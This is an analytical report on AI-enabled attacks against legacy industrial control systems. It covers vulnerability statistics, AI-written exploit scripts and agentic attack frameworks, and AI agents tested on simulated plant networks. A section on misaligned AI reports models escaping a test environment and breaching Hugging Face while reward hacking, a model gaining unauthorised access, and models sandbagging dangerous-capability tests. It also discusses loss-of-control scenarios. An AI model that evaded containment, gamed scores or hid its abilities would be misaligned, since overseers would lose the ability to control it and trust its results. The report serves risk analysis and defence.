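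The security company EmberOT gives a second estimate in a press release published by Weekly Voice, *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026). In 2024 and 2025, 7.5% of advisories concerned products that were past their end of support and would get no fix. Another 45% recommended a hardware upgrade, which many owners have to put off until they can afford it. The unfixable share is therefore 7.5% counting only abandoned products, and could be around half if flaws that require new hardware are included.

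The answer also depends on which list of flaws an analyst uses. Forescout (2026) found that CISA had issued advisories for 22% of the industrial vulnerabilities published in 2025, down from 58% in 2024. EmberOT gives 17.5% for 2025 and 28.3% for 2024. Both companies drew on tracking by the ICS Advisory Project, but they presumably counted different sets of vulnerabilities. EmberOT warns that a vendor with no published flaws may not be looking for them.

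Scans provide some direct evidence of exploitable devices. Rodda and Mavroudis found about 1,200 exposed Rockwell Automation MicroLogix 1400 controllers whose reported firmware version had a critical flaw disclosed in January 2018, more than seven years earlier. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency named the same family of controllers as a target in July 2026, though the reported attacks may not have used that flaw. Newer firmware existed, so these controllers were unpatched but not clearly unpatchable. A scan can't show whether the owners couldn't stop the equipment to update it or had forgotten about it.

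Rodda and Mavroudis also report that about half of the Siemens devices they checked were unpatched. *When will my PLC support Mirai?* (Dodson, Beresford and Thomas, 2020) tracked individual devices for up to four years and found a firmware update on only 0.5% of the Siemens controllers and 1.8% of the Allen-Bradley ones, compared with 22–30% of one maker's building controllers. Updates can be this rare even if about half of the Siemens devices are patched, because a recently bought controller can have recent firmware without ever being updated.

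None of these figures fully covers controllers that are insecure by design. Including them could make both *f* and *u* much higher.

### How many flaws attackers have used

Dragos sorts vulnerabilities into three groups by urgency. In 2025 it put 2% in "Now", which need immediate action; 71% in "Next", which owners can handle with other protections or at the next maintenance shutdown; and 27% in "Never", which rarely need action. The company's summary of the same report gives 3% for "Now", so the figures are approximate.

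More than 2% of flaws are exploitable, because Dragos describes the "Next" group as exploitable over a network too, though without a direct effect on operations. An attacker could still use one of these flaws as a step in a larger attack. The rating is useful for deciding what to fix first, and it depends on Dragos's judgement of what current attackers are likely to do.

EmberOT found that of 2,203 vulnerabilities rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025, only 29 (1.3%) were in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Dragos reports 4% for 2025, possibly because it also learns about attacks from its own investigations. In several cases, Dragos told vendors that attackers were already using a flaw, then waited more than 90 days for public disclosure.

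These percentages are minimums. An operator may mistake an attack for an equipment fault, and Dragos says that 30% of its investigations began with an unexplained operational problem. Some attacks don't need a listed vulnerability. Rodda and Mavroudis cite FrostyGoop, malware that cut off heating in Ukrainian apartment buildings by sending commands to controllers over Modbus, a protocol that doesn't check who sent a command.

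Even if attackers use only a small share of flaws, a plant with many flaws can still be at high risk. If a plant had 50 of the severe vulnerabilities in EmberOT's sample, chosen at random, the chance that attackers had used at least one of them somewhere would be about 48% (1 − 0.987⁵⁰). In a 2025 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, 21.5% of organisations reported a cybersecurity incident in the past year, and four in ten of those incidents disrupted operations. The organisations that responded may not be typical, and some incidents may not have involved a controller vulnerability.

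EmberOT sells a product for monitoring industrial networks, and its finding supports its argument that owners should stop patching by severity score alone. The argument seems right for an owner who can fix only a few flaws a year, but it doesn't show that the other 98.7% are hard to exploit.

### Difficulty or lack of interest

Dodson and colleagues looked for the attacks that experts had long predicted. They obtained data from 120 realistic decoys in 22 countries for the year ending in March 2019. About 1,000 of the 80,000 recorded interactions were attempts to change how equipment behaved, but only nine of those used an industrial protocol. The researchers also found fewer than 30 relevant discussions of industrial systems among more than 70 million posts on hacking forums.

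They concluded that criminals had little skill in this area and little reason to acquire it. The exposed devices came from dozens of makers, each with fewer than 10,000 exposed, compared with billions of phones. Test equipment could cost thousands of dollars. A controller also holds little data worth a ransom, and a plant could treat a locked one as an ordinary breakdown. Criminals could shut down a factory more easily by attacking its Windows computers.

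So the low rate seems to reflect both difficulty and lack of interest. Sending a command to an unprotected controller is easy, but it is harder to write an attack that works on many controller models or to predict what a command will do to the machinery. The reward seldom justified that work for criminals.

A simple calculation shows how AI could change this. An attack on one controller family pays if

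*n* × *v* > *C*

where *n* is the number of reachable devices, *v* is the average value of each one to the attacker, and *C* is the cost of developing the attack. With invented figures of 2,000 devices worth $50 each, the attack brings in $100,000. It isn't worthwhile if it costs $200,000 to develop, but it is if AI cuts the cost to $50,000. Many small families of devices that used to be unprofitable could become targets in this way, even if no new flaw appeared in any of them.

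AI helps attackers less with their other problems. It can't easily find out what an unlabelled controller operates, and it doesn't make a stolen pump setting more valuable. But these obstacles matter less to an attacker who wants disruption rather than money. The attackers who locked water operators out of their controllers in 2026 probably didn't need to know much about water treatment.

Conditions have also changed without AI. Dodson and colleagues predicted that industrial devices would become more alike and therefore more attractive to attackers. Umbelino reports that more than 500 hardware makers now use CODESYS, a software platform for controllers, so a flaw in it can affect many brands. In 2025, half of the newly disclosed vulnerabilities that received a public exploit had one within 24 days, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, which draws on Dragos's research. Censys' *Who's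 Knocking on Your PLC?* describes a more recent decoy that attracted visitors who knew industrial protocols well, though it ran for only nine days.

Owners can reduce their exposure, but don't always do so after an attack. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026) tracked four groups of products that Iranian hackers had targeted or shown interest in. From June 2025 to March 2026, the number exposed fell by 30.9% for one fuel station system but by only 2.8% for Unitronics controllers. CISA had linked Unitronics controllers to at least 75 break-ins between November 2023 and January 2024, 34 of them at US water facilities.

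### Estimates the evidence can support

Of the shares in the formula, researchers have directly studied only reach from the public internet on a large scale, and even there they lack the total needed to turn a count into a percentage. The evidence supports these narrower statements:

- Roughly 110,000 to 135,000 industrial devices were probably reachable from the internet in 2025 and early 2026. Published counts of 70,000 and 180,000 are also reasonable for the methods behind them.
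- More than a thousand of these devices, and probably many thousands, had serious flaws that had been public for years.
- At least a quarter of advisories in 2025 seem to have offered no patch when they came out. The share of installed devices without a usable fix could be well below or well above that.
- Attackers are known to have used about 1–4% of recently published industrial flaws. The true share is probably higher, and it could rise if attacks become cheaper to develop.
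- The number of vulnerable devices that an attacker could reach after breaking into a company's office network is unknown, and may be much larger than the number on the public internet.

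## What have AI systems done against industrial and legacy systems so far?

People have used AI to write attack scripts for industrial controllers and to break into many organisations at once. There appears to be no confirmed public case of an AI agent disrupting a plant on its own. In a controlled test, one model completed an attack on a small simulated industrial network in three of ten attempts. In the known attacks, people chose the targets and mostly relied on weaknesses that were already public.

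### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

The most direct evidence from real attacks is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026), a joint warning from five US agencies: the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA. Attackers were searching the internet for Siemens controllers in the United States that ran outdated software or had weak protection. They used AI to write scripts that exploit known weaknesses in the controllers, some of which had no password or still had the default one. The attackers were most interested in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. They targeted controllers from the S7-200 series to the S7-1500, including versions that run safety functions.

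The agencies think the attackers were probably exploring these sites and preparing to disrupt them later. The attackers had read data from controllers and written data to them, possibly as a test. The agencies don't report any stoppages or damage at the plants. The attackers who locked water operators out of their controllers in July did more visible harm.

The attackers used AI to write the scripts and revise them quickly, drawing on public information about the controllers. They found the targets themselves, using search engines for connected devices. The agencies mention no new vulnerabilities, so owners could have closed many of these openings by installing existing patches, setting passwords, or taking the controllers off the internet. Owners who can't install a patch can still disconnect the controller, but the agencies warn that some may not know it is exposed, because an outside contractor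 manages their remote access.

The agencies didn't name the attackers, count the affected sites, or explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts. Their warning is strong evidence that someone is preparing such attacks, but weaker evidence of how much AI helped. An experienced team might have written the same scripts without AI, only more slowly.

### Agent frameworks

Attackers can also hand over more of the work to agent frameworks, in which a person describes a goal in ordinary words and AI agents turn it into commands and run them. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) reported "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations.

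According to CISA, the frameworks let attackers target more organisations and try more routes into each one, but don't change their methods or the vulnerabilities they target. On 24 November, Britain's NCSC had said that such attacks had risen markedly since September and were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The NCSC thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

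CISA's alert doesn't mention industrial equipment. A break-in at an electricity company counts as an attack on critical infrastructure even if the intruders only reach its email.

*CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) describes AI frameworks that need little human involvement once people have set the objectives. It quotes the FBI as saying that one of them helps attackers "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. In some Canadian cases, attackers gained privileged access to cloud systems less than three hours after selecting a target. As far as public reports show, a person chose each target organisation, though the agents may have chosen how to get in, so these are cases of misuse rather than misalignment.

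For old controllers, the larger number of attacks probably matters more than their speed. A plant that takes nine months to install a patch was already too slow to stop attackers who needed a few weeks, so it makes little difference if they now need three hours. But attackers who can try ten times as many organisations will reach small plants that they used to ignore. If a plant has a 2% chance of an attempted break-in each year, ten times as many attempts would raise that chance to about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

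CISA was probably describing the typical attack when it said the vulnerabilities haven't changed, and there may be exceptions. Greig cites an Amazon report that Chinese hackers allegedly used a framework to find a previously unknown vulnerability while breaking into several Asian universities.

### An AI agent in an industrial security contest

In October 2025 the security company Dragos held a 48-hour industrial security contest in which more than 1,000 teams competed to solve 34 challenges. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cybersecurity AI in OT* how their AI agent, CAI, performed against the human teams.

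CAI was the first to reach 10,000 points, after 5 hours and 25 minutes. It was in first place between the seventh and eighth hours and finished sixth. It solved 32 of the 34 challenges, the last after about 20 hours.

The paper emphasises that CAI reached 10,000 points at a rate 37% higher than the average for the top five human teams. But one of those teams took more than 20 hours, which pulls the average down. CAI's rate was about 18% higher than the average of the other four. It was about as fast as the fastest human team, with a rate only 3% higher, and reached 10,000 points ten minutes earlier.

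CAI got stuck on two challenges. One was a hardware problem that only the top three teams solved, and nobody solved the other. The researchers stopped the agent after 24 hours and suggest that this lowered its final rank. Stopping it probably made little difference, because CAI had already tried both remaining challenges and failed, even with human help. The researchers acknowledge that the final challenges needed specialised knowledge or creative insight beyond current agents.

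People also helped CAI by fetching the challenges, submitting its answers and giving it small hints. CAI used every official hint too. Each one carried a penalty, but the published scores leave the penalties out, which favors CAI in comparisons with teams that used fewer hints.

Everyone who wrote the paper works for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI and features the contest in its promotional material. The contest's official scoreboard supports the basic results, but the paper presents them favourably, and the company stands to benefit from that.

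The contest is weaker evidence about attacks than the ranking might suggest. Nearly half of CAI's points came from examining evidence of past intrusions and recordings of industrial network traffic, which is mainly investigators' work. Every puzzle also had a solution that the organisers knew, and a wrong answer couldn't damage anything.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also describe an earlier test on a real product, in which CAI found flaws in one company's heat pumps and showed that an outsider could change their heating settings remotely. The researchers told the manufacturer in June 2025, but some of the flaws were still unfixed more than 120 days later, even though fixing them required only configuration changes.

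### Tests on simulated industrial networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these, Cooling Tower, models a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. An agent has to get past ordinary computers before it reaches the control system.

At first, no model could complete it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview both got stuck on the ordinary computers. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first to succeed. AISI then tested an early version of Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic published the results in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks.

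| Model | Completed the industrial network | Completed an office network |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5, early version | No | 8 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

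Small improvements on each step can also raise the overall success rate a lot, because one failed step ends the attack. If the seven steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% success rate would mean the model completed each step 84% of the time. Raising that to 95% would increase the overall rate to 70%. The real steps aren't equally hard, but the same effect may help explain why a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a network that the earlier version never had.

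A model's general hacking ability doesn't seem to reliably predict its results on the industrial network. In Anthropic's tests of multi-stage attacks, Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 47% of the time and Opus 5 about 34%. But Opus 5 completed more steps of Cooling Tower on average than Mythos 5. AISI drew no strong conclusion about Opus 5's ability to attack operational technology by itself.

### How the simulations differ from a real plant

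AISI's tests are easier than a real attack in several ways:

- The agent starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in from outside.
- AISI gives it a goal, so it doesn't have to choose a target.
- The network is small, and AISI has deliberately included common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords.
- The range records suspicious activity, but nobody responds to it.

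The lack of defenders matters because it lets an attacker keep trying. At a 30% success rate, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. At a real plant, someone might notice the first failure and cut off the attacker's connection.

AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and thinks the models would probably do better with a higher limit.

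Completing the simulation also doesn't show that an agent could damage a physical plant. At the chemical plant with the steam-heated tank, for example, an intruder who took over the main controller would still have to deal with the separate safety controller.

Another AISI range resembles the office network but has some basic defences. Every computer runs antivirus software, old protocols are disabled, and machines sign their messages. No model had completed this range by July 2026, although Opus 5 once reached step 22 of 23. The result is encouraging for owners who can add these defences, but many legacy systems can't support them because they depend on the old protocols or lack the computing power to sign messages. The test also doesn't show which defence helped most, since AISI added them all at the same time.

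### Newer models and real products

AISI's July results predate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so they may understate what current models can do. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI to measure how well GPT-6 Astra could attack current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard and none in the top category, "elite".

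GPT-6 Astra also found previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one in a widely used database system and one in an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular doesn't mention any industrial products. The results may still matter for industry, because the models that first failed Cooling Tower got stuck on ordinary computers. A model that is better at attacking those computers would reach the control system more often, even without new knowledge of controllers.

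AI companies classify their newest models differently:

- OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, the company says, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.
- Anthropic puts Claude Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two risk tiers. Models in this tier still depend on people to complete large operations. The company adds that Mythos 5.1 is getting closer to the higher tier.

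Each company sets its own thresholds, so the ratings don't show which model is more dangerous. OpenAI's description goes somewhat further than Irregular's results, which include no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Many industrial networks are far from fully hardened, so this limit is little reassurance to their owners.

### Does AI remove the need for rare expertise?

Dodson and colleagues documented that criminals' lack of skill with industrial systems once helped protect plants. The warning from the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA suggests that this protection is weakening, because AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write working attack scripts.

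That seems right for common controllers with plenty of public documentation. But the agencies give no measurements, and the importance of their finding depends on who the attackers were. AI would have given novices an ability they lacked, but it would mostly have saved time for experienced government hackers.

There is less evidence that AI can attack many kinds of industrial equipment. The August attackers targeted several product series, but all were from Siemens, one of the best-known makers. An AI model would have much less information about a rare controller with a secret protocol. Secrecy was already a weak defence, though, and AI could weaken it further. There seems to be no public test of an agent on controllers from many makers.

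Attackers may also need to buy equipment to test their scripts. Suppose an attack on one family of controllers costs $40,000 in labour and $5,000 in equipment to develop. If AI cuts the labour cost by 90%, the total falls from $45,000 to $9,000. The same budget then pays for attacks on five times as many families, whereas it would pay for ten times as many if labour were the only cost.

AI has probably done least to reduce attackers' need to know the plant they are attacking. The August attackers were still reading data from controllers to learn about the sites they had reached. An attacker needs to know little about a plant to stop a pump, but a lot to overheat a tank without triggering its safety system. AI is therefore likely to make crude disruption more common before it makes precisely planned physical damage easy.

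Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that AI will help defenders more than attackers, because sophisticated attackers already have the necessary expertise and owners of industrial equipment don't have enough of it. Their argument leaves out less skilled attackers, who stand to gain the most. Their work on the heat pumps also counts against it, because their agent found the flaws quickly but this didn't protect anyone while the manufacturer left them unfixed.

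Safeguards on commercial models may keep some of this ability from novices. Anthropic's Claude Code refused some of the contest tasks that CAI carried out. But attackers can choose other models. According to CyberScoop, the NCSC found them using cheap open models and illegally resold access to other models.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's safeguards, were six to ten months behind the best models in AISI's 2025 evaluations, and the gap has since narrowed. If they trailed Mythos Preview by the same six to ten months, an open-weight model could complete the simulated industrial network between November 2026 and March 2027. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jump in ability.

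## Would a misaligned AI change the risk?

A misaligned AI would add an attacker that is harder to deter and could affect many sites at once, but there appears to be no documented case of one attacking a legacy system. There is now good evidence that AI models sometimes act against their developers' intentions and can break into other companies' networks, but much weaker evidence that they could cause a catastrophe through old equipment.

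The argument for concern has four premises:

- An AI may act against its developers' intentions.
- It may be able to enter systems that belong to other people.
- Legacy systems will stay vulnerable even if AI helps repair modern software.
- Access to those systems could cause grave harm.

All four have to be true together, so this kind of attack can't be more likely than the least likely premise.

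### Acting against the developers' intentions

Developers train a model by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, and they can't fully predict what it will learn. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, nobody could have told the difference between an agent that collected coins and one that went to that location.

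The main evidence from outside the laboratory comes from July 2026, when OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test and obtained information that raised their scores.

OpenAI later attributed the incident to four patterns of misalignment, according to Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*. The models had persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. They had also engaged in reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that scores well without doing what the developers wanted. In this case, they pursued the score that OpenAI was using to measure their skill.

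The models were misaligned, because nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or wanted the break-in. Some people object that humans caused the incident. Cris Thomas, a security advocate at Semgrep, told Muncaster that people had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and let it continue after warning signs, and he is right about who was responsible. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. This limits what the incident shows, because a released model with its usual safeguards might behave this way much less often.

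Nothing published suggests that the models had a goal of harming anyone. The harm to Hugging Face was a side effect of their efforts to score higher. That is only partly reassuring, since an AI could also stop a pump as a side effect of doing something else.

### Entering other people's systems

The July incident is also evidence of the models' ability. None of the models involved had OpenAI's highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identifies Astra as the first model to receive that rating, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms that Astra had no part in the breach.

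The incident shows much less about infrastructure. Hugging Face is a modern online company, and the models didn't touch any pumps, turbines or medical devices. To disrupt a plant, an intruder may also need to understand industrial protocols and the physical process. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, even the best model failed most of its attempts on a small, undefended simulation of a plant network. But many old controllers carry out any correctly formed command, so once an intruder can reach one, misusing it can take less skill than breaking into a modern company's network.

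Better containment might keep misaligned models away from other people's systems. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that test environments like OpenAI's are "notoriously insecure", whereas nuclear plants often physically cut systems off from the internet. An OpenAI employee replied, in effect, that software barriers will always have gaps, because it is "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Other companies have had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed in April that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access during internal use, which the company discovered when the model emailed a researcher.

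Physical isolation would probably prevent many such incidents during testing, but it can't be enough on its own for a model in everyday use, which has to be connected to something. OpenAI says it now monitors all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and tests, and interrupts high-risk activity.

An AI that already works for a water company wouldn't need to break in. The danger would depend on how critical the equipment is, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. The company can control all of these but has little influence over how the developer trained the model.

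### No documented attack on legacy infrastructure

No public report describes a misaligned AI attacking an industrial controller, a medical device, a satellite or any other legacy system. In the known attacks on such equipment that involved AI, people chose the targets.

The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. New York and California require large AI companies to disclose safety incidents only if they threaten very serious harm, and Booth notes that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the July breach. The OpenAI employee also said that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. A plant's operators might mistake a brief intrusion for an equipment fault. But a large, visible attack would be hard to hide, so it is fairly safe to conclude that none has occurred.

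### Old systems that stay open

There is strong evidence that legacy systems will stay vulnerable, however quickly AI writes patches. Some can be patched only during yearly shutdowns, some use protocols that never check who sent a command, and some have start-up code that nobody can rewrite.

Repairing modern software would leave attackers fewer ways in, but legacy systems would make up a larger share of them. Suppose attackers have 1,000 ways into a country's infrastructure, 200 of them through legacy systems. If defensive AI closes 90% of the other 800, then 280 remain, and the legacy share rises from 20% to 71%. Attackers would then have more reason to learn about old equipment.

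Owners can disconnect a controller, put a filter in front of it or replace it, so the 200 may not all remain open to attack. The premise is therefore more accurate as a claim about the flaws themselves, since many of them will last for years and safety will depend on the protections around them.

### Local damage, repairs and varied equipment

Attackers have already used access to cause harm. In 2026, attackers locked American water operators out of their controllers, which led to boil-water notices, and ransomware in hospitals has contributed to deaths. Booth writes that the July incident could have been much worse inside a hospital or power grid.

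Most of the physical effects have been local and temporary, though. The water operators could run their plants by hand, and a factory reset could restore the modems disabled in the Viasat attack. Many industrial plants also have separate safety controllers that shut down a dangerous process.

Recovery time depends partly on how many sites fail together. If a region's engineers can restore five sites a day, they need less than a day for three sites but twenty days for a hundred. In the larger failure, some towns would wait almost three weeks for help, even if each site is no more damaged than in the smaller one. Shortages of spare parts could make the wait longer.

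Varied equipment makes it harder to attack many sites, because an attack developed for one family of controllers often fails on another. If a region uses forty equally common families, an attack that works on only one can affect at most 2.5% of the region's controllers. AI could make further attacks easier to develop, but even ten would reach at most a quarter. However, some families are much more common than others, and different brands may use the same protocol or software library, so one attack could reach a larger share. Variety therefore makes an attack that works everywhere implausible, but an attack could still cause serious regional disruption.

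### Why an AI might leave infrastructure alone

AI models run in data centres, which need electricity and cooling, so an AI trying to keep itself running would have a reason to protect the power grid it depends on. This is a good argument that it wouldn't attack that grid, but the argument doesn't cover a waterworks or a grid in another region. It also assumes that the AI plans for its own survival, whereas the models in the July incident seem to have been pursuing a test score.

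People could also switch the AI off if they knew which one it was and where it was running. When Hugging Face reported the breach to the police, it did not yet know that OpenAI's models were responsible. It announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. An AI running on computers outside its developer's control would be harder to stop. *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) describes an analysis by RAND, an American research institute, of three possible responses to a catastrophic loss of control. One is to build a "hunter-killer" AI to destroy the first one, which suggests that there is probably no easy option.

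Misaligned AI may also have easier and more useful targets. A pump controller has a weak processor and holds little data, so an AI looking for computing power, money or information would do better elsewhere. The July incident fits this pattern, because the models targeted a company that they inferred might hold material related to the test.

This objection seems largely right about an AI that searches the internet for something it can use, but it is weaker for an AI whose assigned work involves the equipment. If a plant asks an agent to reduce its energy use, the agent needs to adjust the controllers. The plant's own agent may therefore be more likely to cause trouble than an AI that breaks in from outside.

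### How a misaligned AI differs from human attackers

A government considering an attack on another country's power grid has to worry about retaliation, and a criminal has to worry about prison. An AI has no territory or freedom to lose. Its developer can shut it down or retrain it, but this threat could lead it to hide its actions rather than refrain from them. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them high scores would lead to restrictions.

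Deterrence also requires knowing who attacked. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Governments might therefore punish an uninvolved country for an AI's attack.

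Patience matters because flaws in old equipment can last for many years. Human attackers can already be patient. Those who read data from Siemens controllers in the United States in 2026 were probably preparing to disrupt the sites later. Developers often replace a model within months, so a misaligned model that stays under its developer's control may have less time than a government does. The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI beyond human control would be in no hurry and could have billions of years to carry out a plan. That is true only if people have already lost control permanently, which is a large part of what critics doubt.

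Many copies of an AI can also run at once. The research nonprofit METR found that more than 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Muncaster. People can direct large numbers of agents too, so the number of agents alone doesn't show whether an attack came from misalignment or misuse.

A more distinctive danger is that copies of one model may all fail in the same way. Suppose 100 plants each use an AI agent that has a 1% chance per year of seriously misbehaving. On average, one plant a year will be affected, whether or not the agents fail independently. If they do, the chance that ten or more misbehave in the same year is less than one in ten million. If they are identical and a single cause affects them all, there is a 1% chance each year that all 100 misbehave. Real agents would fall somewhere in between, and plants could reduce the danger by using different models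 or updating them at different times.

Human attackers often have more dangerous aims than a misaligned AI would. A terrorist or a hostile government may want civilians to suffer and will look for the equipment where an attack would cause the most harm. A misaligned AI might be pursuing a goal unrelated to the plant and have no reason to maximise the damage. However, it might also have no reason to stop, whereas a criminal who wants a ransom has an incentive to restore the equipment after payment.

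### The dispute over catastrophe

Experts disagree widely about whether AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Some think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others consider human extinction plausible. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to calculate the odds. People who estimate the chance of "doom" also don't all mean the same thing by the word.

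Developers and researchers have tried to be more precise. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, divides loss of control into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses numbered levels of severity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines the "severe harm" it is meant to prevent. These standards, the state reporting laws and RAND's research on extinction differ enormously in the harm they concern:

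| Standard | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Reporting laws in California and New York | A risk that over 50 people die or are seriously hurt, or that property damage exceeds $1 billion |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Institute for Security and Technology, level 5 | Harm at scale, with control mechanisms fundamentally compromised and corrections ineffective |
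| RAND's study of extinction | The death of every human being |

Nobody appears to have documented a cyberattack that killed more than 50 people by manipulating a controller or medical device. An attack that disabled many hospitals or water systems at once could plausibly kill more than that. Reaching OpenAI's threshold would probably require failures that spanned a large area and outlasted backup supplies and manual operation.

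Extinction is much harder still. Michael Vermeer, who led the RAND study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would be very hard for an AI to kill everyone, though not impossible. The researchers studied nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that an AI would need to:

- have extinction as an objective;
- control the key physical systems that create the threat;
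- persuade people to help it, and hide its actions for long enough;
- keep operating without people to support it.

Legacy systems look like a poor way for a misaligned AI to cause human extinction. Access to old controllers could help it only to control physical systems, and Vermeer's examples are nuclear launch systems and chemical manufacturing, not pumps. Shutting down power and water could also make it harder for the AI to keep operating.

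The study leaves open the question of catastrophes short of extinction. Vermeer explains that the team deliberately excluded global disasters and the collapse of society because some people would survive them. An infrastructure failure that killed a million people would be compatible with all its findings.

Smith and colleagues' exercise began with a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and were spreading through the world's computers. The scenario also gave AI control of systems that run water and power supplies. Many participants thought the United States couldn't respond adequately, and they named more resilient infrastructure as one of three priorities. The exercise is useful evidence about how prepared officials felt, but it doesn't show that an AI could gain such control, because the designers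 wrote that into the scenario.

OpenAI's rules have focused more on what a model can do than on which equipment it might affect. Its framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is still in development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. That rule is sensible given the July breach, which happened during internal testing. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

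OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists cyber offence and loss of control as separate risks. An attack on a waterworks by a misaligned AI would involve both. A model might have enough skill to break into poorly protected equipment and a slight tendency to exceed its instructions, neither of which would look alarming by itself. This combination matters more with legacy systems because their weak protection lowers the skill an AI would need.

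The Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually. If so, smaller incidents would probably give owners some warning, but a plant that replaces its controllers every fifteen years would need that warning very early.

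## Can defensive AI make up for missing patches?

Defensive AI can't make up for most missing patches on legacy systems. It mainly speeds up finding flaws and writing fixes, but most of the delay comes from approval, delivery and plant shutdowns. By November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 629 of them. AI might repair old firmware without the manufacturer's help, but there is little public evidence that this has been done on equipment in use.

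### From a discovered flaw to a repaired device

To patch a system, someone has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it, get any approval it needs, deliver it to the owner and install it. AI has helped most with the first two steps. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several organisations using its model Claude Mythos Preview now find bugs more than ten times faster. Many of them also use the model to write patches, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

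AI can also do some of the testing, such as checking that a patched program still gives the right answers, but people usually make the final decision. TNW (2026) reported in August that a person had to approve every patch from a new Anthropic scanning scheme. The remaining steps depend on certifiers, each company in the supply chain, and the plant's next shutdown.

Suppose a plant stops once a year and its controller needs a patch. These times are invented, except that the average wait for a yearly shutdown is half a year:

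| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Write the fix | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| Test it | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Obtain approval | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Deliver it through suppliers | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Wait for a shutdown | 26 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Total | 52 weeks | 45 weeks |

AI makes writing the patch four times faster and testing it twice as fast, but this shortens the whole repair by only 13%. Even if both steps took no time, the plant would still wait 40 weeks.

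Meanwhile, AI may find more flaws. If the plant used to receive ten relevant patches a year and each took 52 weeks to install, it had about ten known, unpatched vulnerabilities at any time. If AI triples the number of patches and each takes 45 weeks to install, the plant has about 26. The flaws were already in the equipment, but more people now know about them.

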